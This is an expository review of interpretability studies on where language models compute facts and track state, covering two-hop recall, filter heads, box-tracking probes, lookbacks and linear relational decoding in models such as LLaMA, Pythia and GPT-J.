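Questions that combine two facts offer some evidence about facts from pretraining. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first identify the performer as John Lennon and then recall that his wife was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the subject of the second fact, but his name is not in the prompt for the early layers to process. The model therefore has to recall his wife from a representation of Lennon that it produced itself.

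Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied where the two steps happen in six LLaMA and Pythia models. They built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata and removed those a model could answer by a shortcut, for example if it also completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono. They then compared questions a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong although it could recall each fact separately.

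They read the vectors with a method called Patchscopes. They inserted the vector at "Imagine" into a different prompt, in place of the "x" at the end of a list of names with short descriptions, such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation, x". If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they counted the vector as encoding him. They looked for Yoko Ono at the final token in the same way.

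The table shows how often each person could be decoded and the average layer where decoding first succeeded. The last column gives the results of a further experiment on the wrong answers, described below.

| Model (layers) | Lennon at "Imagine", correct answers | Lennon at "Imagine", wrong answers | Ono at the final token, correct answers | Wrong answers that back-patching could correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
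| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 9.1 | 73%, layer 16.2 | 41–42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 48%, layer 7.4 | 71%, layer 16.9 | 32–36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 46%, layer 11.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 | 39–47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 57%, layer 29.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 78%, layer 4.9 | 80%, layer 14.1 | 56–66% |
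| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 61%, layer 6.3 | 77%, layer 13.5 | 62–63% |

(Lennon and Ono stand for the corresponding people, places or works in all the questions.)

In every model, the intermediate answer appears at "Imagine" in earlier layers than the final answer does at the final token. Both "the performer of" and "the spouse of" come before "Imagine", so the model could in principle start the second step there. Biran and colleagues' test does not rule this out, since they looked for the final answer only at the final token.

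They also blocked attention from the final token to "Imagine", seven layers at a time, and looked for the intermediate answer at the final token. By at least one of their measures, important information passed between the two tokens in 78% to 97% of the correctly answered questions. On average, this first happened between 31% and 40% of the way up the network.

In all six models, the MLPs at the final token also promoted the answer to these questions more often than the attention heads did. Geva and colleagues found the opposite for one-step questions in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. One would expect this difference if the model recalls the second fact at the final token instead of copying it there, although the models and counting methods also differ.

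Patchscopes may place the first step in too early a layer, because the vector passes through the remaining layers of the second prompt before the model generates any text. If the vector encodes only "the performer of Imagine", those layers might retrieve the name. The method also counts a success if any of three attempts at any insertion layer produces the name. The reported layers are therefore better for comparing the steps than for locating them exactly.

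*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, examines how the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas" with "Austin". The researchers identified and manipulated an internal representation of Texas, the intermediate step. They used the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces a model's MLPs with more interpretable components trained to imitate them, then traces how these components affect one another. The example confirms that a model can take both steps internally, without writing "Texas". But the tracing describes a substitute model, and a single successful example cannot show how often the second step comes too late.

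### The cost of late recall

Suppose a model stores the fact about Lennon's wife in early MLPs that respond to his name. In the two-step question, LLaMA 3 8B forms a representation of Lennon only around layer 9, after its earliest layers have run. For one-step questions, Hochman and colleagues found that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B needs, on average, only about five layers of processing at the subject. If the later layers don't also contain the fact, the model can fail the two-step question even though it answers "The spouse of John Lennon is" correctly.

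Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with a method they call back-patching. They ran the prompt once, saved one token's vector after some layer, and ran the same prompt again with that vector inserted at the same token in an earlier layer. In the second run, the early layers could then process a representation that normally forms only after them. They tried this at "Imagine" and at the final token, with many combinations of source and target layers.

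For 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token, at least one combination produced the correct answer. At the final token, the successful vectors tended to come from upper layers and to work best when inserted into low ones. At "Imagine", they came mostly from lower layers, and inserting them into high layers never helped, presumably because too few layers remained to finish the second step.

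These figures measure how many failures back-patching can repair, not how many result from late recall. A 32-layer model has about 500 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and the researchers counted a success if any pair worked, so some successes may have been accidental. Even when a success wasn't accidental, the vector may have needed either the facts in the early layers or just more layers of computation. Back-patching provides both, so a success doesn't show which was needed.

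The timing of the first step only partly supports the explanation. In LLaMA 3 8B, the intermediate answer appeared three layers later when the model went on to fail than when it succeeded. The delay was smaller in LLaMA 3 70B and Pythia 12B and negligible in LLaMA 2 7B, while in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the intermediate answer appeared slightly earlier in the failures. Late resolution of the first step therefore can't account for all the errors. In the LLaMA models, back-patching worked more often at the final token than at "Imagine", so the second step may be the more common point of failure there.

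Back-patching is not a practical remedy, because no one knows in advance which layers to combine for a given question. Biran and colleagues expect chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its intermediate steps, to work much better. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, his name passes through the early layers like any other subject, and the model can retrieve his wife's name as it would for a one-step question.

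## Question order and the choice between early and late evaluation

The causal mask prevents a model's computation at one token from depending on later tokens. The computation at the name therefore can't depend on the question in "Beats Music is owned by", but it can in "Who owns Beats Music?" Changing the word order is a simple way to test whether a model extracts the attribute at the final token only because the question comes late.

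In the most detailed comparison of this kind, *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of a few items and a question such as "Find the fruit", placed either after the list or before it. Unlike the question of who owns Beats Music, this one gives an attribute and asks for the item that has it. But the model still has to combine the question with knowledge from its weights, since the prompt doesn't state that a peach is a fruit.

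### Moving a request from one list to another

Suppose the list is "Binder, Peach, Watch, Scooter, Phone" and the question after it asks for the vehicle. In the middle layers of Llama 3.3 70B, some attention heads at the final token attend mainly to "Scooter", whose key best matches their query. To test whether the query contains the request, Sen Sharma and colleagues moved queries between prompts:

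1. They ran the model on a source prompt that asks for the fruit in a different list, and saved the queries of the chosen heads.
2. They ran it on the prompt that asks for the vehicle, and replaced those heads' queries with the saved ones.
3. They checked which item in the second list now had the highest probability.

If the answer changes from "Scooter" to "Peach", the queries carried the request for a fruit to a list they had not come from. The causality score is the share of the $n$ prompt pairs where this happens:

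$$\text{causality} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_{c \,\in\, \text{list}_m} P_m(c) = c_m^{\text{target}}\Big]$$

Here $P_m$ is the patched model's prediction for the second prompt of pair $m$, and $c_m^{\text{target}}$ is the item in that prompt's list that answers the source question.

Patching one head at a time often had too little effect, because other heads compensated. The researchers therefore trained an on-off mask over all heads to find a small set that works together. For object categories, this gave 79 "filter heads", fewer than 2% of the total. They then tested the same heads on other attributes, using only prompts that the model answers correctly. Some tests put a priming prefix, such as "Recall the nationality of these people", before the list.

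| Attribute in the question | Llama 3.3 70B | With priming | Gemma 2 27B | With priming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | 0.863 | | 0.824 | |
| Person's profession | 0.836 | | 0.770 | |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.670 | 0.410 | 0.455 |
| Person's nationality | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.305 | 0.404 |
| Rhyme | 0.041 | | 0.018 | 0.037 |

Random heads scored zero. The heads under study scored 0.80 even when the source list contained no fruit, so the queries can't simply encode a particular answer such as "Plum". Sen Sharma and colleagues also swapped the keys of the target item and an unrelated item after moving the query. The model then chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases, which shows that the heads select the item by its key.

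Blocking these heads from reading anything except a start marker reduced the model's accuracy at selecting an item to 22.5%, while blocking random heads left it at 99.6%. Not every question about a list depends on such heads. The researchers identified a separate set for each type of question, and with the relevant set blocked, the model was still 90% accurate at counting items and 99% accurate at saying whether a matching item was present.

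When the question comes last, a key can't depend on the request. The heads can therefore pick out the peach only if its vector already encodes that it is a fruit, or if the key matrix derives this from the peach's identity. The first possibility is the early enrichment described by Geva and colleagues. The second raises the same ambiguity as a head's value-output map.

Llama answers 99% of the nationality questions correctly, so the low score for nationality doesn't reflect a lack of knowledge. The researchers think that filter heads work better when the relevant information is already in the items' vectors, and the gains from priming support this. A model may therefore encode a person's nationality more strongly in the vector at their name when earlier text makes it relevant. But the final token can also attend to the prefix, so part of the gain may come from a clearer query.

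### The question before the list

Llama selects the right object 99.3% of the time in either order, but moving queries between two question-first prompts almost never changes its answer. Gemma shows the same contrast:

| Source of the queries | Patched into a question-last prompt | Patched into a question-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Question-last prompt | 0.824 | 0.412 |
| Question-first prompt | 0.190 | 0.055 |

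Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that when the question comes first, the model checks each item as it reads it and stores the result, which they call a match flag, in the item's vector. At the final token, the model then only has to find the flagged item, so changing the request there has little effect.

To test this, they replaced the vectors at each item, in every layer, with vectors for the same word from a neutral text that contains no question. This removes any flag but keeps the item's ordinary meaning. Accuracy fell to 46.1% with the question first but stayed at 96.1% with the question last. The replacement itself therefore does little harm, and the question-first format depends on something that the question adds to the items. Accuracy in that format was still well above chance, which is 17% for a list of six.

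In a second experiment, the researchers put a flag on the wrong item. For example, if the question asks for the musical instrument in "Printer, Highlighter, Ukulele, Chair, Mirror, Locket", they would take the vectors at "Chair" from a run that asks for furniture, and the vectors at every other item from runs whose questions that item does not answer, so that only "Chair" has a flag. They also replaced the vectors of the last two tokens, one layer at a time, with those from a prompt that asks for a third item, such as the locket.

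After this last replacement in an early or middle layer, Llama consistently chose the flagged item, in this example "Chair", although the questions asked for an instrument and for jewellery. It would have had no reason to choose "Chair" if the early question had only made it encode each item's category more strongly. The result therefore suggests that the item's vector contains something closer to "this is the answer".

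When the question came last, inserting the flag made almost no difference. This is weak evidence, because the causal mask already makes the items' vectors the same for any two questions that follow the same list. Substituting neutral vectors is the better control.

The choice between early and late evaluation is a matter of degree, because a model can use both at once. Queries from Llama's question-first prompts still have a causality of 0.398 in question-last prompts, so the final token forms a usable query even when the flags make it largely unnecessary. In Gemma, a query from a question-last prompt overrides the flags in 41% of cases.

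These results come from fixed prompt templates and four models of the Llama and Gemma families, and most of the scores come from a single random sample of 512 prompts. But they show that a model can do much of the computation at an item's own token when the question permits it. The two-step questions of Biran and colleagues may be another example, since "the performer of" comes before "Imagine" and the performer can often be decoded at "Imagine" in early layers.

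### Box contents that change over the text

The category of a peach is the same in every prompt, and the model can learn it in training, but the peach's location in a story depends on the text. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied whether models keep track of such information before a question requires it. Their texts describe the contents of seven boxes, then list up to twelve operations, such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2". Each text ends with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

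A model could update its record of all the boxes after each operation, or wait until it reads which box the question is about. To distinguish these, Tang and colleagues trained three sets of linear probes on the vector at the final token, "the", with one probe for each of 100 possible objects:

- A global probe predicts which of the seven boxes contains the object, or that none does.
- A local probe predicts whether the object is in the queried box.
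- A mention probe predicts whether the text has mentioned the object.

In CodeLlama 13B, the global probes' accuracy on objects mentioned in the text stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The local probes reached almost 0.9, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and the mention probes were also accurate. The final token therefore contains information about which objects occurred and which are in the queried box, but little about where the rest are. Llama 3.1 70B gave a similar result.

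The figure for the local probes makes them look better than they are. If the text mentions seven objects and one is in the queried box, a probe that always answers "no" is right 86% of the time. Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of objects in the box that the probe finds, and precision is the share of objects it reports that are in the box.

| Position of the local probe | Model | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Recall | Precision |
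|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final token, "the" | CodeLlama 13B | 89% | 63% | 57% |
| Box number in the query | CodeLlama 13B | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Box number in each operation | CodeLlama 13B | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in each operation | Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 51% | 15% |

The probes at the operations test whether the model updates a box's contents as soon as an operation changes them. If it does, the vector at "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1" would have to encode both the watch and whatever was already in the box. In CodeLlama, accuracy is almost the same as at the final token, but precision is much lower, so the probes mostly fail. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model puts the contents together only after the query.

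However, they tested the operations only in the last layer, because the probes at the final token had worked best there. Since no attention head can read the last layer's output, this test could easily miss a record that the model keeps for later use.

They also considered whether the final token works through the operations in order, one layer after another. If it did, probes for a box's earlier contents should peak in accuracy at lower layers than probes for its final contents. They found no such sequence in either model, even though they used only examples the model had answered correctly.

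How well the models can do the task also matters. Excluding empty boxes, CodeLlama named exactly the right objects in 12.6% of cases after one relevant operation and 2.4% after seven. It did much better at naming a correct object first, which is all the single-operation experiments require. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B reached 91% after one operation and 57% after seven, but the probes used prompts without examples. A model that solves the task more reliably might store more complete information about the boxes.

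### A removal tag and the errors it predicts

Tang and colleagues next examined how a model avoids naming an object that is no longer in the box. Adding a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" lowered the jar's rank relative to other objects among the possible next words. The jar's rank also fell, though by less, when the question was about a different box.

The researchers trained further probes to tell whether an object in a given box exists, does not exist or has been removed. The probes could read this from both the object and the box number in the removal sentence, and were more accurate at the box number. But when the researchers erased the probes' directions at the box number, the model still left out the removed object. Erasing them at the object in early layers often made the model name the removed object again.

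The model therefore seems to use a tag on the word "jar" that means "removed" without specifying the box. This works in the original dataset because no two boxes contain the same kind of object, so an object removed from one box can't be in another. Tang and colleagues devised three situations where such a tag should cause errors. The table shows how often the model wrongly left the object out, and how many of those errors disappeared when the researchers erased the tag in the layer where erasing it worked best.

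| Situation | Errors, CodeLlama 13B | Errors, Llama 3.1 70B | Repaired, CodeLlama | Repaired, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3; the question is about Box 3 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill; the text removes the one in Box 0 and asks about Box 3 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, puts it in Box 0 and asks about Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

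The errors support the explanation because Tang and colleagues predicted them from the mechanism. The two-pill case is the clearest. In the hat case, the text contradicts itself, and a reader could reasonably assume that the hat is gone.

Llama has a 1% error rate for the peach, so it correctly treats the later "put" as overriding the removal and doesn't rely on such a tag alone. The tag therefore explains CodeLlama's behavior better than the larger Llama's.

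### Models trained to report the state at every step

Transformers can keep an up-to-date state at every position if their training requires it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small models to follow three or five objects through a sequence of up to 100 rearrangements. Most of the experiments began with a Pythia model of 160 million parameters. After every rearrangement $a_t$, the model had to output the current order $s_t$, so the training loss covered all positions:

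$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=0}^{99} \log p(s_t \mid a_0 \dots a_t)$$

Linear probes could read the state at each position, but the models did not compute it one rearrangement at a time. A sequence of rearrangements gives the same result however one groups it, so $a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$. In the method that best fits many of the models, each layer combines two neighbouring groups, which doubles the number of rearrangements covered by the vector at position $t$:

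$$h_{t,\ell} = a_{t-2^{\ell}+1} \cdots a_t$$

After one layer, the vector at $a_3$ represents $a_2a_3$, and after two layers it represents $a_0a_1a_2a_3$, which gives the current order. Seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements, since $2^7 = 128$. Probes and activation patching both showed this pattern. Other models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then used a similar method to compute the rest of the information needed to determine the order. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in either group of models.

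Tang and colleagues suspect that their own models behaved differently because the box texts name every object, so a model can retrieve the relevant words later. The training objective may also explain the difference. Li and colleagues' objective in effect required the state at every position, so computing it was immediately useful. Ordinary text rarely requires the contents of all seven boxes after each sentence. The early states in the small models therefore don't show that a model computes a state before it is needed.

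Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. None of the pretrained models it tested, including closed frontier models, reliably handled tasks where a variable's new value depends on its old one.

### Lookbacks

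A model can also prepare for later questions without working out their answers. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must say what Carla believes the cup contains. Most of the published analysis uses the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, with 80 correctly answered stories per experiment.

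While reading the story, the model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second among its kind. It then stores the IDs of Carla and the cup at "coffee", alongside the drink's own ID. When the question arrives, copies of the IDs for Carla and the cup reach the final token. Attention heads there match them with the copies at "coffee" and retrieve the ID "second drink". Later, the heads use this ID to retrieve the word "coffee".

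Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. The address is the stored copy that a later head can match, the pointer is the copy at the final token, and the payload is what the head retrieves.

They confirmed the two steps by copying in the final token's vector from another story, where the answer was "tea", the first drink. Between layers 34 and 52, the copied vector made the model answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. Beer was not the correct answer in either story, so the vector must have contained a position rather than a drink. From layer 56 onwards, the model answered "tea", which shows that the vector now contained the word.

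Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this method because they process a text without knowing which question will follow. Storing an address next to each useful piece of information lets a model answer many possible questions without wastefully working out every answer in advance. So before the question, the model records only which pieces of information belong together, and it selects among them later.

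### States spread over several positions

If a probe finds no up-to-date state at one token, the state may still be spread over several tokens. Suppose a text reports three changes to the number of coins in a jar, +3, −1 and +2, and that the model stores each change $d_k$ only at the end of its own sentence. A probe at the last sentence can read the 2 but not the total of 4. Yet an attention head that gives each sentence a weight of one third would write

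$$\tfrac{1}{3}(d_1 + d_2 + d_3) = \tfrac{1}{3}(3 - 1 + 2) = \tfrac{4}{3}$$

which is the total divided by the number of sentences. The complete information is thus in the model, one attention step away, although no single position contains the total before the head adds it up.

The removal tags resemble this example. Tang and colleagues found each tag in its own sentence, and probes trained to read earlier tags from later sentences performed close to chance, so the model seems to keep a separate record of each change. If the final token combined these records without regard to their order, the model would make errors like CodeLlama's with the peach.

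Their results are therefore evidence against a complete, up-to-date record at the positions and layers they probed, but they do not show that the model had no information about the boxes before the query. A probe that reads several positions at once could find more, but its success would be hard to interpret, because a flexible enough probe could itself compute the contents of every box from the words.

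Interventions at a single position can mislead in the same way. In another experiment, Prakash and colleagues added sentences about whether one character could see the other's actions. They then took vectors from a story where the character could see, copied them into one where the character couldn't, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink.

- Copying the vectors at the visibility sentence worked in layers 10–23.
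- Copying those at the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31.
- Between these layers, neither replacement worked alone, but making both together did.

The researchers propose that in layers 24–31 the visibility sentence contains an address and the later tokens contain the matching pointer, so changing only one breaks the match. Replacing both works, which is unsurprising because it also transfers much of what differs between the two stories. But the two failures show that information can affect the answer even when changing it in any one place has no effect.

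### What carries over to facts stored in weights

The box experiments provide little evidence about whether "Apple" is present at the "Beats Music" tokens. A model can learn that association during training and retrieve it as soon as it has processed the name. It can't learn the contents of Box 1 in advance, because they differ from text to text. It also can't revise earlier vectors when the contents change, so an up-to-date record would need a new vector after each operation. A model could easily retrieve stored facts early and still compute changing states only at the end.

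Lookbacks don't transfer directly to factual recall either. An attention head can retrieve "coffee" because the word is in the story, but "Apple" does not occur in the prompt "Beats Music is owned by". For a similar lookback to work, the model would first have to store the owner at the tokens for "Beats Music", or a component at the final token would have to supply it.

The experiments with lists are closer to factual recall, because they draw on knowledge in the weights. They show that a model can answer the same question by different routes, depending on where the question appears in the prompt. A finding that a model extracts an attribute at the final token may therefore hold only for prompts that put the subject first. In "Who owns Beats Music?", the question comes before the name, so the model could retrieve the owner at "Music" in response to it. Finding "Apple" there with a probe would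 not show that the model also retrieves it when it reads the name alone.

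## What a probe at the subject token can read

If a model works out an attribute while reading a name, a probe should be able to find it in the vector at the subject token. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes found such attributes for invented biographies. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tried this on knowledge GPT-J had learned from ordinary text. Their 47 relations range from country capitals and company chief executives to the past tenses of verbs. In about half of the relations, they could read the answer for most subjects.

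### A linear map for each relation

An ordinary probe learns from labelled examples, but Hernandez and colleagues derived theirs from the model itself. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let $s$ be the vector at "Davis" after some layer, and $F(s)$ the last-layer vector at the final token, from which the model predicts "trumpet". With the rest of the prompt fixed, $F$ stands for everything the model does between these two points. It is a complicated function, but near one subject $s_0$ a linear approximation may be good enough:

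$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J(s_0)\,(s - s_0)$$

Here $J(s_0)$ is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which entry $i$ of the output changes with entry $j$ of the subject's vector.

To get a map for the whole relation, the researchers averaged over eight subjects $s_1, \dots, s_8$:

$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b, \qquad W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i} J(s_i), \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i} \big(F(s_i) - J(s_i)\,s_i\big)$$

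LRE stands for linear relational embedding. The factor $\beta$, 2.25 for GPT-J, compensates for the averaged Jacobian, which underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another.

For each of the eight subjects, the prompt began with the other seven as worked examples. These examples reveal the relation before the name appears, so the vector at the name could depend on the question. To check this, the researchers also applied the maps to vectors from prompts that contained only the name. The results were similar, so the information the maps read is available without a question.

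### Faithfulness and causality

Hernandez and colleagues tested the maps in two ways, using only facts that the model completes correctly. *Faithfulness* is the share of new subjects for which the map's highest-scoring word matches the model's own prediction. *Causality* is the share of cases in which the map can be used in reverse to change the model's answer. To make Miles Davis play the guitar, they took the output vector $o'$ of a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and changed the vector at "Davis" to

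$$\tilde{s} = s + W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

where $o$ is the original output and $W^{\dagger}$ an approximate inverse of $W$. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts "guitar".

| Relation | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and its superlative | 79 | 93% | 99% |
| Country and its capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete and sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
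| Landmark and country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Product and the company behind it | 30 | 31% | 54% |
| Company and headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person and father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company and chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

For 48% of the relations, faithfulness was above 60%. With a threshold of 50%, the figure would be about two thirds. But many of the successes are linguistic relations or common associations, such as the gender people associate with an occupation. Only seven of the 26 factual relations were above 60%, and three of those have countries as their subjects. A fourth, the university a person attended, scored higher because the researchers compared only the first token of each answer, and many of these answers start with "University".

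These scores may somewhat underestimate what the vectors contain, because the researchers chose the layer for each relation by how well edits worked, not by faithfulness. Still, the relation between a product and its company, the closest to the Beats Music example, scores 31%.

Linear methods fail most clearly on companies' chief executives. None that the researchers tried exceeded 6% at any layer, although GPT-J names the right person for dozens of companies (69 by one count in the paper, about 90 by another). The researchers note that the worst relations have names of people or companies as answers, and suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

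The number of answers can't fully explain the difference in scores, since superlatives have more answers than products do and still score three times as high. A superlative mostly follows from the adjective by a rule, whereas the model has to memorise each product's maker separately. It also has to memorise capitals, but there are few countries, and ordinary text mentions them often.

High faithfulness is good evidence that the subject's vector matters, because the map is the same for every subject and differences between its outputs can come only from the vectors. Faithfulness was much lower when the researchers applied the method to the static embeddings, so the maps depend on what the early layers add. But the Jacobian also includes the value-output maps of the heads that read the name, so part of the association may be in those weights.

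A successful edit is weaker evidence that the attribute was in the vector. Like activation patching, it would work even if the vector only identified the musician and the model recalled the instrument at the final token. This may be one reason causality is higher than faithfulness for almost every relation.

### The attribute lens

Hernandez and colleagues also used the maps to read any vector $h$ in the model, a method they call the attribute lens:

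$$p = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\text{LRE}(h)^{\top} W_U\big)$$

The result $p$ gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The method is the logit lens with the relation's map applied first, so it shows an answer to one chosen question instead of the next word. The prompt "Bill Bradley was a" mentions neither sport nor education, but a lens for each reveals attributes of Bradley, a former basketball player who studied at Princeton.

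To test the lens when the model's output is wrong, the researchers wrote prompts designed to make GPT-J answer falsely. One kind states a falsehood twice, such as that the capital city of England is Oslo, and then begins the sentence a third time. Another states the falsehood once and tells the model to repeat it exactly. They tried 11,891 prompts of each kind and read the vector at the last mention of the subject.

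| Prompt | Model's first choice is correct | Lens's first choice is correct | Correct answer in the lens's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood stated twice | 2% | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat the falsehood | 3% | 63% | 78% |

The vector at "England" therefore often supports the correct answer even when the model gives a different one. But in this example, "The capital city of" comes before "England", so the result does not show that "London" could be read from the name alone.

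### The specific relation or a broader property

A linear map meant to read a landmark's country might instead read whichever country is most closely associated with the landmark. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying the map for one relation to the subjects of another. They trained their maps on true answers instead of computing Jacobians, so their scores measure accuracy rather than agreement with the model.

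In the original 47 relations, most maps worked best on their own relation, but some also worked well on others, in several cases scoring above 70%. To study this, Christ and colleagues built a set of 79 relations with deliberate overlaps and found that the maps fell into groups. Maps that produce countries, for example, were partly interchangeable, as were those that produce antonyms. The map for the gender associated with an occupation even did better on character traits than the map trained on character traits. Maps scored close to zero on relations from groups that had nothing in common with their own. The same grouping appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

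Some overlaps had nothing to do with meaning. The map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because "smallest" and "small" often start with the same token. Another group of maps, including the one for a computer chip's manufacturer, seemed to do little more than copy part of the subject's name.

Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties such as "country" or "gender", not specific relations. The gender result supports this only weakly, because the scores were around 65% and a question with two possible answers is easy to guess. The country group is more convincing because there are many possible countries.

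They also found that one compact model with fewer than a million parameters could replace all 47 maps, which total about 788 million, and score higher than the Jacobian method on facts the compact model had been trained on. On new facts from the larger set of relations, it averaged 42%, against 30% for always giving the most common answer. It could produce a working map for a new relation only when its training data included a very similar one.

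A probe for someone's citizenship may thus be reading a country associated with that person, such as their country of birth, rather than their citizenship. It would still look accurate if most people in the data are citizens of the country where they were born. A researcher could check by testing the probe on people whose citizenship and country of birth differ.

The two parts of the map also seem to have different functions. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) reduced the map to $Ws$ by removing the constant $b$ and the factor $\beta$. In GPT-J, faithfulness fell only from 95% to 90% for 14 relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, but from 61% to 40% for the other relations. They also tested Llama 7B on the colours of things in several languages. The complete map scored 70%, $W$ alone scored 19%, and adding $b$ to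 the subject's vector without using $W$ scored 45%.

Since $b$ is the same for every subject, it can only favour answers that suit the relation in general, much as the relation heads of Chughtai and colleagues favour countries when the prompt asks for one. So part of a map's success on facts comes from narrowing down the type of answer, not from information about the particular subject. Xia and Kalita did not test causality. Their best results are the least relevant to factual recall, because a model can form a plural from the word itself.

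### Explanations for a probe's success or failure

A probe's accuracy has several possible explanations, and each predicts something that a further experiment could check.

| Result | Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The probe reads the wrong layer or token | The same kind of probe succeeds at another layer, or at the token after the name |
| Failure | The attribute is there in a nonlinear form | A small nonlinear probe succeeds on new names, but fails on vectors from a model that never learned the facts |
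| Failure | The probe had too little training data | Accuracy on new names keeps rising as the researcher adds more examples |
| Failure | The attribute is not there until the model processes the question | Probes fail at every layer and token of the name, and the model still answers correctly when those vectors come from a model that never learned the fact |
| Success | The attribute is there and the model uses it | Changing it at the name changes the answer to this question but not to others about the same subject |
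| Success | The attribute is there but the model does not use it | Erasing it from every layer that later tokens can read leaves the answer unchanged |
| Success | The probe infers the attribute from correlated features | The probe gives the typical answer for untypical subjects, although the model answers correctly about them |

The choice of layer can matter a great deal. In GPT-J, the map for an athlete's sport worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then became much less faithful. The decline disappeared when Hernandez and colleagues removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport came directly after the name. They suggest that in the upper layers, information for predicting the next word replaces information about the subject in the vector at the name.

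Lack of data is a particular problem for relations in which almost every subject has its own answer. For example, the dataset has 298 companies and 287 chief executives. A standard classifier needs several examples of each answer, so it can't learn to recognise a chief executive who appears only once. The Jacobian method avoids this problem because its output is a vector that can represent any word, including one not among the eight examples.

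The wrong choice of layer probably doesn't explain the failure on chief executives, since the researchers tried every layer. More examples might help, although for most relations the results stopped improving after about five. The remaining explanations are that the subject token encodes the attribute nonlinearly or that the model recalls it at the final token. Hernandez and colleagues favour a more complicated, nonlinear process, possibly spread over several layers, but their experiments are consistent with both explanations. Weight grafting, which Nief and colleagues used to demonstrate final-token recall, could help decide between them if someone taught the model new chief executives.

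A probe's success is also easy to misread. Suppose a model's vectors at brand names encode each brand's industry but not its owner, and a researcher trains a probe to detect whether Apple owns a brand. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Industry | Brands | Owned by Apple | Probe's answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 100 | 80 | Apple | 80 |
| Other | 100 | 5 | Not Apple | 95 |

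The probe is right for 175 of 200 brands, or 87.5%, whereas always answering "not Apple" would give 57.5%. However, it answers "Apple" for every electronics brand and "not Apple" for every other brand, so it is wrong about all 20 electronics brands with a different owner and all five Apple brands in other industries. A probe that read the owner itself, with the same 87.5% accuracy in every industry, would get about 22 of these 25 right. Testing the probe on new brands does not reveal the problem if they have the same mix of industries and owners.

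Erasing the probe's direction might not expose the error. If the model also uses a brand's industry to work out its owner, the erasure would make its answers worse, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the direction represented Apple. Testing the probe on the exceptions is better, provided that the model itself answers correctly about them.

### Decoders that answer in words

Some methods replace the probe with a second language model that receives a vector and describes it in words. In Patchscopes, which Biran and colleagues used for two-step questions, this decoder needs no extra training. Other decoders are trained on many vectors paired with questions and answers. A researcher can then give the decoder the vector from "Music" and ask "Who owns this company?" without building a separate probe for ownership.

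In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in 2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether such answers reflect what the examined model knows. They began with six relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 8B, a trained decoder averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. But the same model also scored 64% without access to the vectors, when it read only the prompt and the question. The benchmark therefore cannot show that a decoder has found anything in the vectors beyond the text.

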